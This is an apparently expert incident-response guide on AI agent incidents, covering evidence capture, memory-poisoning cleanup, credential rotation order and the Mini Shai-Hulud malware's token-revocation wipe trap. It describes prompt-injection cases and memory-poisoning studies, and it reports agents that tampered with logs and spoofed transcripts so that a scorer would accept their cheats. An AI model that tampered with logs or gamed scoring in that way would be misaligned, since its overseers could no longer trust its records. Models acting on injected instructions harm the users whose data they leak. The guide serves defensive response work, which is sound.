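Investigators often don't get the full trace. Gruber and Hilgert found that the scaffold stores whatever the provider sends, which for leading models now tends to be a summary and an encrypted version of the original. They still found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash comprehensive and useful.

Suppose the invoice agent's trace contains the sentence "The user wants copies sent to the auditor." This shows that the model produced that explanation before it forwarded the invoices, but not that the accountant asked for copies or that the auditor exists. The investigator should search the saved context for the source of the idea. An email containing a hidden request to copy in an auditor would be evidence of prompt injection. If nothing in a complete record mentions an auditor, the model may have made the auditor up, and it becomes more likely that nobody told the agent to forward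 the invoices.

The trace is therefore most valuable as a guide to what to check next. It can help investigators choose between explanations that fit the same visible behaviour. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, let an email with hidden instructions extract private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a real request, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They wanted the trace, the activity logs and documentation of Copilot's defences to help settle this.

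A trace with no sign of bad intent also doesn't clear the agent. If the database's log shows that the agent deleted 3,000 records, the agent still deleted them even if its trace describes tidying up duplicates.

### Logs the agent could write to

The agent may have been able to change some of this evidence. OpenClaw keeps its transcripts in the user's home folder, and its tools may include editing files and running commands. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the transcript with the event log, because a tool call that appears only in the log may indicate tampering. This can expose a careless edit, but if the agent can write to both files, a match is only weak evidence that neither was changed.

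*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that during the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to make a scoring program accept their cheats. Greenblatt was one of three outside investigators who worked at OpenAI's offices. According to noze's summary of their report, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

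The best protection is the separate log platform that CISA recommends, provided that it receives each event as it happens and the agent's credentials don't give access to it. Letting the agent add entries but not delete them is weaker, because it can still add false ones. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record the requests that pass through it, and the database can keep its own list of deletions. Robert Saul, who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, writes in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2025) that evidence "does not exist" if nobody collected it before the incident.

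Meghnagi and colleagues list the minimum to keep: prompts, outputs, tool calls, searches of the agent's document store, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. These logs will contain personal data, so they need access controls and a limit on how long they are kept. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) says that storing them cheaply and tamper-resistantly is still an open research problem.

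The traditional rules for handling evidence apply here too. Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators to bring their own programs rather than trust those on the compromised machine. They also suggest making a checksum of each copy, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. The checksum can reveal later changes to the copy, but it can't show that the original was accurate. Investigators should also note how far each machine's clock is off, since a few seconds can reverse the apparent order of two actions by a fast agent.

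Responders should copy the agent's context before asking it to export its own logs or explain itself. The request adds text to the context, and in a long session this may cause the scaffold to replace older material with a summary.

### When copying takes ten minutes

Capturing evidence conflicts most directly with containing the agent when the agent is still doing damage. Suppose a customer-service agent is deleting 300 customer records a minute, and none of them are backed up. A full snapshot of its server takes ten minutes. Ending the run takes five seconds. Freezing the server also takes five seconds, and it suspends every program on the server while leaving the memory intact.

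| Choice | Records lost from now on | Evidence in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Capture first, then stop | About 3,025 | Saved, though it changes during the copying |
| Stop first | About 25 | Lost |
| Freeze, then capture | About 25 | Saved, if the freeze works |

The evidence justifies losing another 3,000 records only if capturing it would save more than that on average. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the memory contains the only clue to a second agent, which would otherwise delete 20,000 more records before anyone found it. Capturing the memory first would then save 2,000 records on average but lose 3,000, so if freezing is impossible, the responders should stop the agent and accept the loss of evidence.

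More generally, let *h* be the permanent harm per minute, *T* the minutes that capture takes, *p* the chance that the memory holds a vital clue found nowhere else, and *L* the harm that the clue would prevent. Capturing first is better than stopping first only if *h* × *T* is less than *p* × *L*. In this example, the two products are equal at 200 deletions a minute.

If a separate system already records nearly everything the agent does, *p* might fall to 1%, which would lower the break-even point to 20 deletions a minute. A company that keeps such logs can stop its agents sooner because it would lose less evidence.

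The numbers here are invented, and responders won't know *p* or *L* precisely at the time. But they can usually tell whether the harm is fast and whether it is reversible. Rozen (2026), in *AI Agent Incident Response in Cloud-Native Environments*, thinks these two factors should determine how quickly to contain an agent. A payment agent may need to be stopped in under a minute, whereas containing one that summarises documents might be less urgent.

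Freezing the agent avoids most of the dilemma. Even with a 20% chance that the freeze loses the memory, the expected loss is 25 records plus 20% of 2,000, or 425, compared with 2,025 for stopping first. But a freeze has the same gaps as other stops. Sub-agents elsewhere keep running, a restart service may kill the frozen agent and start a new copy, and the database may continue deletions the agent has already requested unless somebody cancels them there. Freezing one server also doesn't extend time limits elsewhere, so a hosted workspace can still expire while responders copy the memory.

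Rozen's preferred compromise is a "soft quarantine", in which responders cut the agent off from outside systems but leave its process running while a monitor in the operating system keeps recording. Rozen runs ARMO, a company that sells this kind of monitoring. A quarantined agent can still alter its own files and context, so freezing it, where possible, preserves more evidence.

Responders can usually capture some evidence even without either option. Copying the whole server's memory takes ten minutes, but the agent's context is only text, perhaps a megabyte of it, and takes a few seconds to copy. Responders can block the agent's access to the database, copy the context, and then end the run. They lose the rest of the memory but keep the part most likely to explain the deletions.

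Capturing all the evidence before stopping the agent is right when waiting would do little harm, for instance because the agent is idle between scheduled runs or a backup can restore whatever it changes. It may also be right if responders suspect that stopping the agent would trigger a deadman switch that does more damage than the agent is doing now. If the harm is fast and permanent and nobody can freeze the agent, they should stop it at once and work from the records it couldn't reach.

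## Finding and removing what the agent left behind

Once responders have stopped the agent and copied the evidence, they can start cleaning up its persisted state, meaning anything that outlasts a session and can affect later ones. Much of this state may be useful, such as a year of notes on how each supplier likes to be paid. The harmful part may also have spread, because agents and the programs around them keep using old material to write new material.

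### Where state persists

For each kind of state, responders need to know what reads it back and when. This determines how soon it can do harm and how they can check that it has been removed. The invoice agent could have left something in any of these places.

| Kind of state | What reads it back, and when | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | The memory system, usually at the start of a session, when it adds matching entries to the context | Deleting the entry and whatever the agent wrote from it |
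| Document index | A search tool, whenever the agent looks something up | Deleting the document, then its index entries |
| Instruction and settings files | The scaffold, usually when it starts | Restoring a known good version and restarting the scaffold |
| Hooks | The scaffold or the operating system, at the event that triggers them | Deleting the setting and the program it runs |
| Scheduled jobs | The scheduler, at the set time | Disabling and then deleting the job, on every system that has a scheduler |
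| Accounts and tokens the agent created | Any program that logs in with them, at any time | Disabling the account and revoking its tokens |
| Caches | The program that keeps the cache, when a similar request arrives | Clearing the cache |
| Notes that other agents can read | Those agents, when they open the shared folder, ticket or channel | Moving the note out of reach, then checking what its readers wrote |
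| Weights trained on the agent's transcripts | The model, on every call | Going back to earlier weights, or training again without the transcripts |

A document index is a searchable store of passages from a company's files. It keeps its own copy of each passage, so a poisoned document may still turn up in searches after someone deletes the file.

Hooks and scheduled jobs are more urgent to remove than a false note because they can start programs, including the agent itself. Mini Shai-Hulud planted hooks for this reason. Shared notes are easy to overlook because the agent that reads them may belong to another team. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used what other agents had left.

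Weights are the hardest case. If a company has trained a model on the agent's transcripts, nobody can find and delete the part of the weights that came from one transcript. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers on agents that update their own memory, skills or weights, describes coarser options. The company can detach an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added to a model, or go back to a checkpoint from before the training. It should then test whether the behaviour has gone, including in any other model that inherited the adapter.

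### How often a planted memory affects later sessions

Most of the experiments concern long-term memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) added one malicious instruction to a single tool result in an agent's first session, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. It tested 93 such series, each 3 to 35 sessions long, with GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems. The memory system gave the agent old entries before each session and stored new ones afterwards.

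The agent carried out the instruction in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of the series, depending on the memory system. When the researchers had another model refine the wording for each memory system, the range rose to 30–71%. Four of the five systems stored the original instruction nearly every time. They differed more in how often they retrieved it, from 33% to 90% of later sessions.

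*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) separately tested what happens after a false memory is stored, by placing false memories among harmless ones and opening new sessions with six models. If the new request was related to the false memory, the memory-selection program returned it 90–98% of the time. In related tests where the model could act through tools, a returned memory led to the planted action 60–89% of the time. Getting the false memory stored was much harder with some models, so the success rate in those tests for the whole chain, from storage to action, ranged from 3% to 66%.

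With unrelated requests, the same program returned the false memory only 3–18% of the time. A responder who checks a cleaned agent by asking it to book a meeting room will therefore probably miss a false memory about invoices that is still there, so the test has to involve invoices.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also tested the clean-up. It ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of scaffold, memory system and model. In one case, an attacker planted a standing rule in the agent's memory to share a home's lock and camera details with an after-sales group without asking again. Across all cases, the planted memory persisted 84.2% of the time and led to the harmful result 50.3% of the time.

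They then gave each poisoned agent a general clean-up request that did not name the bad entry. The agents removed or neutralised the entry in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases they did so without losing any memory they were supposed to keep. The best and worst combinations, at 93% and 21%, both used the A-MEM memory system, with different scaffolds and models. An agent's success at cleaning its own memory therefore depends heavily on the set-up, and a company can't assume that one product's result applies to another.

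Telling the agent that it is wrong is even less effective. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes how an agent can accept a correction in conversation and later repeat the error, because the false entry is still in storage and the memory system retrieves it again.

### Why deleting the entry is not enough

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant her new door code. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate note of the code. A week later it writes a profile of her from the summary. If she then deletes her message, the code is still in the summary, the note and the profile.

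In one test, researchers planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write the memory. In 60 cases, the model copied the exact secret into something else it wrote. After ordinary deletion of the original messages, someone with all the files could still recover 70 of the 71 secrets. Some copies were in places an ordinary user would never look, such as database pages that the software had marked as free. In mem0, a popular memory system, the delete command writes the old text into a history table, which is useful as evidence but is also another copy to deal with.

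Files that still contain a secret matter less if the agent never uses them, so *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent could still reveal. The researchers deleted the original record of a secret but left a summary that contained it, then asked one direct question. Agents that had seen the secret gave it in 68% of cases in one test set and 64% in the other. Otherwise identical agents that had not seen it never did, in 200 cases per set. When the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted record, the exposed agents no longer gave the secret either.

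That is good evidence that deletion can end the effect, but the conditions were favourable. The summaries repeated the original text word for word, and the test software had an exact record of which summary came from which record. Saleh and colleagues also tried storing a secret only as three separate parts, with a rule for joining them, so a responder who searched the memory for the complete secret would have found nothing. Three models reassembled it in 62–99% of cases.

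Both of these studies are about privacy, but a false instruction can spread through summaries the same way a door code can. Existing memory systems don't handle this well. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) deleted, corrected or otherwise invalidated items in six of them and found that 69.8–94.3% of the affected material remained available to the agent.

The survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguishes between blocking an event, repairing an item and repairing a descendant. A company blocks an event when it stops the invoice agent from using its mail tool, and repairs an item when it deletes the false memory that made the agent forward invoices. If last week's summary picked up the forwarding instruction from that memory, the summary is a descendant and also needs repair. The survey found plenty of research on blocking but very little on repairing descendants, or on whether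 the problem returns once the agent starts learning again. A product's high block rate is therefore no evidence that it leaves a clean memory.

### Cleaning by descent

The systematic way to find the copies is to follow how the agent and its software made them:

1. Mark the bad item.
2. Mark everything that an agent or program wrote using a marked item.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass marks nothing new.
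4. Remove each marked item, or rebuild it from unmarked ones.

The marking always finishes, because the number of items is finite and every pass except the last marks at least one more. The items form a graph, with an arrow from item *u* to item *v* whenever something used *u* to produce *v*. The marked set is the set *F* of bad items plus everything that can be reached from *F* by following arrows. Zhao and colleagues use this definition, and *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) similarly defines deletion in a conversation as removing the matching content and all messages derived from it.

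Here is how it works when an email with a hidden request has given the invoice agent a false memory.

| Item | What the agent wrote it from | When responders mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory entry: "The auditor needs a copy of every invoice" | The email | At the start |
| Weekly summary | The memory entry and that week's invoices | First pass |
| Monthly summary | That weekly summary and three others | Second pass |
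| Forwarding rule in the mailbox settings | The monthly summary | Third pass |

The fourth pass marks nothing, so the marking is complete. A search for the word "auditor" might have found the first three items, but it would have missed the forwarding rule, which contains only an email address. The rule is also the most dangerous of the four items, because the mail server will keep forwarding invoices even if nobody runs the agent again.

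The responders should take all four items out of use before repairing any of them, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. They can then delete the memory entry and the forwarding rule, rewrite the weekly summary from that week's invoices, and rewrite the monthly summary from the new weekly summary and the three other weekly summaries. They have to rewrite the weekly summary first, because a monthly summary based on the old version would include the auditor again.

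Marking covers only what came from the bad item, so the responders also have to trace the item back to its source. Here the source was an email, and they should have started by marking it. If the email stays in the mailbox, the next agent to read it may create the same memory.

Rebuilding often fails because too little good material survives. In two sets of tests by Zhao and colleagues, trying to rebuild everything possible after a deletion restored only 24.6% and 5.5% of the candidates for repair. Supplying a corrected version of the bad item, instead of just deleting it, raised the figures to 48.8% and 35.6%. So if responders know the auditor's real instructions, they should put those in the memory before rebuilding the summaries.

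The method also depends on a record of what the agent used to write each item. Ameur and colleagues compared two rules for deciding what counts as use. The strict rule counts everything in the model's context when it wrote the item, while the looser rule counts only the three pieces of context most similar to the item. After deletion, the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets were still readable with the looser rule, and none were with the strict rule.

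However, the strict rule removes far more. When Ameur and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the messages, the rule removed 73% of the memories that the model had written. If a summary draws on *f* messages and responders remove a random share *p* of all messages, the chance that the summary survives is about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When the share is 1%, that chance is about 37% for a summary of 100 messages and about 96% for a summary of four.

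Companies can therefore make a future clean-up much less destructive by having their agents write memories from a few messages at a time. When Ameur and colleagues used four messages at a time, removing 1% of the messages meant losing only 3.8% of the memories. Even with the longer summaries, the loss was mostly temporary. The model's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion, then returned to 27.9 once the model had rewritten the lost summaries from the surviving messages.

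Many agents have no such record. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, points out that a system that summarizes its memories without keeping track of the originals destroys the links that a clean-up would follow. Responders then have to use cruder methods, such as deleting everything the agent stored after a certain date or everything that came from outside the company.

*memorywire* (2026), which describes a common format for agent memory, compares seven procedures for cleaning up a memory store containing 30 planted harmful entries. Each procedure received a score from 0 to 1 for removing the bad entries, keeping the good ones and preventing the bad ones from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored best, at 0.64. Software that looks for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the planted entries looked like ordinary facts. When an entry from a trusted source mixed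 a harmful instruction with a true fact, the only automatic procedure that removed it was wiping the store, so a person has to read such entries. The same person designed the format and the test, and 30 entries is a small sample, but the poor result for content scanning is a reason not to rely on scanning alone.

### What to remove first

During eradication, responders should deal with every program that can write to the agent's memory or files before they delete stored material, because any of these programs, not just the agent, can restore what they remove. Stored items that can start such a program, such as hooks and scheduled jobs, should be dealt with at the same stage as the programs themselves.

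Responders should delete sources before copies for a similar reason. If they delete a poisoned passage from a document index but leave the document, the next indexing job will add the passage again. If they delete the document first, the passage stays in the index until they remove it, but it doesn't come back.

A background job can refill a memory very quickly. The software described in *memorywire* keeps recent items in short-term memory, and by default a job runs every 60 seconds to copy the most important ones into long-term memory. A clean-up of the invoice agent could go like this:

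- **10:00:05** A responder deletes the false entry from long-term memory.
- **10:00:20** The responder searches long-term memory and finds nothing.
- **10:01:00** The job copies the same entry across from short-term memory.
- **10:02:00** A new session starts and reads it.

The deletion worked and so did the check, but the agent has the false memory again two minutes later.

A sub-agent can do the same thing more slowly. If one of the invoice agent's sub-agents loaded the false entry at half past nine, the entry stays in its context even after the responder deletes the stored version. When the sub-agent finishes at eleven, the memory system may store a record of its session that repeats the instruction. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent such copies by leaving old memories out of the session records, but copies appeared anyway, presumably because the agent had repeated or acted on the instruction.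 In 18–40% of later sessions where a memory system returned the planted instruction in any form, at least one returned item was a copy made after the first session. With the refined wording, the figure was 37–63%. Deleting only the first entry would have left all those copies.

Pulipaka and colleagues note that some memory systems also write memories in a separate process after a conversation ends. Stopping the agent doesn't stop that process, so responders have to pause it or let it finish before they begin deleting.

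Filtering what an agent saves to memory does not replace removing what is already there. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that stopped an agent from saving a deleted secret again. It blocked the new copy but left in place the summary that already held the secret. The filter may still be useful during a clean-up. When one model was allowed to save the secret again, the number of cases in which it revealed the secret in a fresh session rose from 64 of 76 to all 76, although the effect was inconsistent in two other models.

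Putting this together, the order for the invoice agent would be:

1. Stop the sub-agents, the memory and indexing jobs, and any program that synchronises files. Disable hooks and scheduled jobs.
2. Find the source, and mark everything that descends from it.
3. Take all the marked items out of use, and save a copy of them with a note of how they are connected.
4. Delete the source.
5. Delete or rebuild the descendants, starting with those closest to the source.
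6. Restart the memory and indexing jobs one at a time, wait for each to complete a run, and search again.

The third step protects the evidence as well as the agent. Chen, Feng and colleagues advise quarantining items and recording their connections before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the only record of what else needs repair. Accounts and tokens that the agent created can also give something write access, so they would belong in the first step, but revoking credentials early has its own risks.

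The last check should cover the stored files as well as the agent's behaviour. In one of Yang and colleagues' banking tests, a memory system had stored the planted instruction word for word but didn't return it when the agent searched. The agent would have passed a test that day but might have failed a later one that used a different question. Responders should also read the agent's full replies. In Saleh and colleagues' tests, a scoring program designed for a different answer format recorded no leaks from two models, although their replies contained the secret in about three-quarters of cases.

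### When to rebuild instead

Cleaning removes only the items that responders have identified as bad. Rebuilding starts from an empty or earlier system and brings back only what they have reason to trust, so an item they missed doesn't survive unless it was already in the material they restore.

Rebuilding is usually safer if there is no reliable record of what the agent used to write each item, or if the agent could have edited that record. It also makes sense if most of the memory has already been marked for removal. When 73% of the items have to go, the responders will be rewriting most of the memory anyway. Settings files and servers are easy to replace from known good copies, so there is little reason to search them for changes. For weights, returning to an earlier version is generally the only dependable choice.

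*ElephantAgent* (2026) shows on a small scale how well restoring a checkpoint can work. An injected instruction persisted in all ten trials on an unprotected agent. In ten trials on a version that saved regular checkpoints, the system returned to the last checkpoint before the injection and made the later, polluted state unusable. All ten recoveries succeeded, typically in under two seconds. But the system had identified the right step every time, and there was hardly any later work to lose. If an attacker has been feeding instructions to an agent for three weeks, restoring a clean backup means losing three weeks of memories, and somebody first has to work out which backup is old enough.

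Losing good memories can also produce new errors. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had to name a button in an office program and had the same wrong answer stored in three memories. A full reset removed all three, but the agent then gave a different wrong answer because it had lost useful context. When another method deleted only the three bad memories, the agent still gave the original wrong answer. Replaying the affected steps of the task produced the right answer. An unfinished task may therefore need to be rerun from the point where a bad memory first affected it, even if that memory has been deleted.

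Restoring only part of the system can be worse than leaving it alone. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent removed malicious code from a project, checked the result and recorded that the project was safe. The user then rolled the files back to an earlier version that still contained the malicious code. The rollback did not change the agent's record, so the agent resumed with a note that the project had passed its check. Responders who restore files should also restore the agent's memory and task records to the same point in time, or delete those records and make the agent repeat its checks.

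Cleaning is the better choice if the memory contains things that exist nowhere else, the bad items are few, and the record of how the agent wrote them is complete. Most clean-ups will probably use both methods. For the invoice agent, the company could reinstall the server and its settings, and write new summaries from the ledger. The accountant's notes on suppliers may have taken a year to build and can't be recreated from the ledger, so the accountant could read them and copy the correct ones into a new, empty memory.

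## Changing credentials too early or too late

The usual advice is to revoke a stolen credential at once, and this is normally right. A thief who has copied the invoice agent's mailbox key can use it from any computer, so nothing the company does to its own server will stop them. Revoking the key at the mail provider takes a minute or two and works even if nobody knows who the thief is. Marinho (2026) writes in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that revoking at once has been correct in almost every supply-chain incident he has worked on, although his article is about an attack in which it was dangerous.

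Rotating a credential means revoking the old one and creating a new one. These two actions carry different risks and don't have to happen together. The company can revoke the mailbox key now and create its replacement tomorrow, if it can manage without the invoice agent for a day. Marinho warns against the reverse, a common mistake in which a team hands out new keys and feels safe even though the old ones still work.

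### How early rotation fails

A running agent can pick up a new key as soon as it arrives. If the invoice agent's scaffold reads the mailbox key from a settings file and the accountant pastes a new key there, the agent regains access the next time the scaffold loads the file. Similarly, the keystroke recorder on the accountant's laptop captured the new password. The danger comes from creating the new key, so responders can revoke the old one immediately and withhold the replacement until they have stopped whatever could read it.

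Revoking tokens also achieves little if the intruder can make more. Many services accept any token with a valid signature, and anyone who holds the signing key can sign new ones. A standing authorisation causes a milder version of this problem. If an app has permission to request tokens on the accountant's behalf, it may still be able to request another after one is cancelled.

Revoking a credential may also warn an adversary, because their next request will fail. This hardly matters if they had only one key, but if they have others, they can use those to create an administrator account before responders find the remaining keys. Responders can reduce this risk by listing the exposed credentials first and then revoking them all at once.

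Malware can also do damage when it detects the revocation, as Mini Shai-Hulud could.

### Signing keys before tokens

Microsoft 365 shows why a signing key has to change before the tokens that depend on it. Some companies let their staff log in to it through their own server, called AD FS. The server checks the person's password and uses a certificate's private key to sign a statement of who they are. Microsoft 365 accepts the signature and issues two tokens. The access token opens mail and files for a short time, and the refresh token lets the person's software get new access tokens without another login.

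CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) tells administrators responding to an incident to revoke refresh tokens only after issuing new AD FS certificates. It doesn't explain why, but if administrators revoke the tokens first, an intruder with the old private key can still sign a statement that they are the finance director and receive a new pair of tokens.

| Time | The company revokes tokens first | The company replaces the certificate first |
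|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | It revokes every refresh token | It installs a new certificate, and Microsoft 365 stops accepting the old one |
| 14:05 | The intruder signs a false statement and gets new tokens | The intruder signs a false statement, and Microsoft 365 rejects it |
| 14:10 | It installs a new certificate | It revokes every refresh token |
| 15:10 | The intruder's refresh token from 14:05 still works | The last of the old access tokens expires |

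The final row also shows why the intruder keeps some access for a while even when the company follows the right order. Nobody can revoke a Microsoft 365 access token, so it works until it expires, by default after one hour. The intruder may therefore still have access when responders start cleaning mailboxes at 14:15. The revocation step also forces every user to log in again, so a team that does it too early has to repeat it and disrupt the whole company a second time.

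OpenAI's response to its own agents in mid-2026 involved a signing key too.

### The attack of 11 May 2026

Mini Shai-Hulud was malware in the tools around coding agents, not a misbehaving agent. It stole credentials and hid in coding agents' settings, among other places.

It spread through npm, the public registry from which most JavaScript developers download packages. On 11 May 2026 it got into packages from TanStack, an open-source project whose most popular affected package has more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). TanStack's own account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, describes how this happened without anyone stealing a maintainer's password:

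- **11:11 UTC** The attacker updates a code change they have proposed to TanStack on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code. An automated test runs the attacker's code.
- **11:29** That code has planted files in a store that TanStack's release system also uses. Two minutes later the attacker withdraws the proposal.
- **19:15** A maintainer accepts an unrelated fix. This starts the release system, which loads the planted files.
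- **19:20 to 19:26** The planted program copies a publishing token from the release system's memory and publishes 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes later. By then the malware was stealing publishing tokens from people who had installed the packages and using them to add itself to those people's packages. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages by the end of the day. OpenAI was among the companies affected but said the attackers had not touched user data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*. This attack was separate from the incident with OpenAI's own agents that summer.

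The following evening the attackers, a group called TeamPCP, published what appears to be the malware's complete source code. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) analyses a copy saved before GitHub removed the original.

On a developer's computer, the malware searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys. Snyk found that it also took saved transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because developers sometimes paste secrets into their sessions. The malware then added a hook to the project's Claude Code settings and a similar task to the settings of VS Code, a popular code editor. Either one could rerun the malware the next time someone used that tool in the project. Uninstalling the bad package would not have removed the hook or the task.

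The malware also used stolen GitHub tokens to copy these settings into shared projects, so a colleague who had never installed the package could infect their computer by opening a folder. It recorded these changes under the name "claude", with an email address that imitated Anthropic's GitHub app. A responder who trusted that name might have stopped an uninvolved coding agent and left the malware running.

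### The token monitor

On some computers the malware also installed a background program called gh-token-monitor. Every 60 seconds it sent the stolen GitHub token to GitHub to look up the token's owner. If GitHub rejected the token, the program deleted the user's home directory, which usually holds nearly all of that person's files. If GitHub didn't reject the token within 24 hours, the program shut itself down.

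The attackers wanted people to know about the threat. When the malware stored a stolen token on GitHub, it used the label "IfYouRevokeThisTokenItWillWipeTheComputerOfTheOwner".

The malware's source code checks a GitHub token, though some accounts of the attack name an npm token as the trigger. The difference affects what responders can safely do first, because the malware needs the npm token to publish infected packages, and revoking that token should not have set off the monitor in this version. npm itself invalidated many publishing tokens after the attack, according to VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. As a result, automated releases failed until their maintainers supplied new tokens.

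Most victims probably didn't have the monitor, though nobody responding on the first evening could have known this. The source code shows that the malware installs it only after its main method of sending out stolen data has failed and it has fallen back on GitHub, and only if the stolen token's owner belongs to no GitHub organisation. Many professional developers belong to at least one.

There is little evidence that the monitor ever wiped a victim's computer. Datadog Security Labs found that the code would carry out the deletion but reports no case in which it did. The software company Infinum prepared carefully for the trap and then found no infected machines, according to its *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*. Grafana Labs did have infected machines and rotated credentials on the day of the attack. Its detailed *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*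 (2026) mentions no wipe, but the malware had run on automated build machines, where the monitor may never have been present. Responders should still treat the threat as real, because the code works and a victim whose computer was wiped might not publish anything.

### Removing the trap first

The first day's advice conflicted. TanStack told anyone who had installed an affected version to rotate their credentials, without specifying the order of steps or mentioning the monitor. Heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket recommended rotating all secrets immediately. A researcher warned about the monitor in a GitHub comment within hours, and Snyk told readers to disable it before revoking anything. Teams that had read only the earlier advice and acted on it quickly were therefore at the most risk.

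Marinho gives the best-explained order, written for a version of the malware that appeared in August. With one step added from Infinum's response, it goes like this:

1. **Tell everyone not to revoke anything yet.** Infinum sent a message to all its engineers before it touched a single credential, because one person acting on instinct could have triggered a wipe. It then scanned every company computer centrally, so that nobody had to investigate their own.
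2. **Disconnect the infected machine from the network, but leave it on.** The monitor acts only when GitHub answers with a refusal. With no connection there is no answer, and the malware can't send out any more stolen data either.
3. **Copy the monitor's files.** They include the token, the command it would run and the time it started, which shows roughly when the exposure began. The monitor deletes these files when it finishes, so they may be gone the next day.
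4. **Remove the monitor, then the hooks and the malware's other files.**
5. **Revoke and replace the credentials from a clean computer.** The npm token comes first because it lets the malware spread. GitHub, cloud and other credentials follow.
6. **Find out what the attacker did with them.** This means looking for packages nobody meant to publish, unfamiliar projects on GitHub, and odd activity in the cloud logs.

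Marinho also recommends rebuilding any machine on which the malware definitely ran. A new token stored there would be exposed to whatever the responders had missed.

The published orders differ on when to save evidence. Snyk's instructions are to delete the monitor's files without copying them. JFrog Security Research (2026), in an analysis of a June variant, also puts removal before saving evidence. Copying first seems better if the machine is already offline, since the monitor can do no harm in the meantime. If the machine has to stay connected, disabling the monitor is more urgent than copying it.

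The monitor's design suggests that responders could revoke the GitHub token as soon as the infected machine is offline, without waiting for the clean-up. They would have to keep that machine offline until somebody removed the monitor, because its first check after reconnecting would be refused. They would also have to be sure that no other computer had a monitor for the same token, and a developer may well use the same account on a laptop and a desktop. This uncertainty is a good reason to follow the slower order when there is time. If the attacker is already using the token, it is probably better to isolate every machine known to be infected and then revoke the token at once.

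Isolation is safe only against this kind of trigger. Datadog Security Labs reported at the time that an earlier Shai-Hulud worm, from November 2025, tried to delete the home directory if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen. Cutting the network while that version was running could have caused the same damage that isolation prevented in May. Suspending the whole machine, where possible, avoids both triggers.

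The type of isolation may matter too. The monitor treats a range of error codes as a refusal, including the one web filters commonly use for a blocked page, so a company filter that intercepts the request and returns its own error could conceivably trigger the deletion. Unplugging the cable or turning off the wireless connection avoids this problem.

### Miasma and other variants

Once the source code was public, anyone could adapt it. On 1 June 2026 attackers used a descendant called Miasma to infect at least 32 packages belonging to Red Hat's cloud services. Miasma's source code appeared on GitHub about a week later, and SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* describes it. In August another version infected keyv and cacheable, two sets of packages that many others depend on.

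| Version | What triggers the damage | What the malware does | When the trap expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | The worm can neither spread nor send out data | Tries to delete the home directory | No waiting period |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | GitHub refuses the stolen token | Deletes the home directory | After 24 hours |
| Miasma, June 2026 | GitHub refuses the stolen token | Deletes the home directory | After 72 hours |
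| August 2026 | GitHub refuses the stolen token | Runs a command that the attacker can choose | After 24 hours |

A team that had learned in May to wait 24 hours before revoking credentials would have triggered the trap in June. The August version is even harder to plan for because, Marinho reports, the attacker supplies the command remotely and can change it, so responders can't tell what it will do by studying an old copy. Microsoft found that this version, too, installs the monitor only as part of a fallback.

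Miasma has a second background program that checks GitHub every hour for signed instructions from the attacker and runs them. A responder who removed only the token monitor would leave the attacker a way back in and time to react to the responder's next steps. SafeDep counted 13 AI coding tools whose settings Miasma can alter, so checking the Claude Code and VS Code settings is no longer enough.

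JFrog Security Research found another variant, called Hades, in Python packages from 6 June. In some of them, the malicious file begins with text meant to make AI coding assistants ignore their safety rules. This adds prompt injection to an attack that previously needed no model. Asking a coding agent to inspect an infected project is therefore risky unless the agent has no credentials and no network access.

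### What waiting costs

While responders are removing a monitor, the attacker can still use the stolen credentials elsewhere. Smith's *Keyv npm Worm Poisoned 444 Packages* cites SafeDep's count of 2,234 malicious versions of 444 packages between 09:35 and 13:18 UTC on 4 August, or about ten a minute. Not all of them could have been prevented, but a maintainer who spent an hour copying evidence before revoking an npm token could have given the worm an hour to use it.

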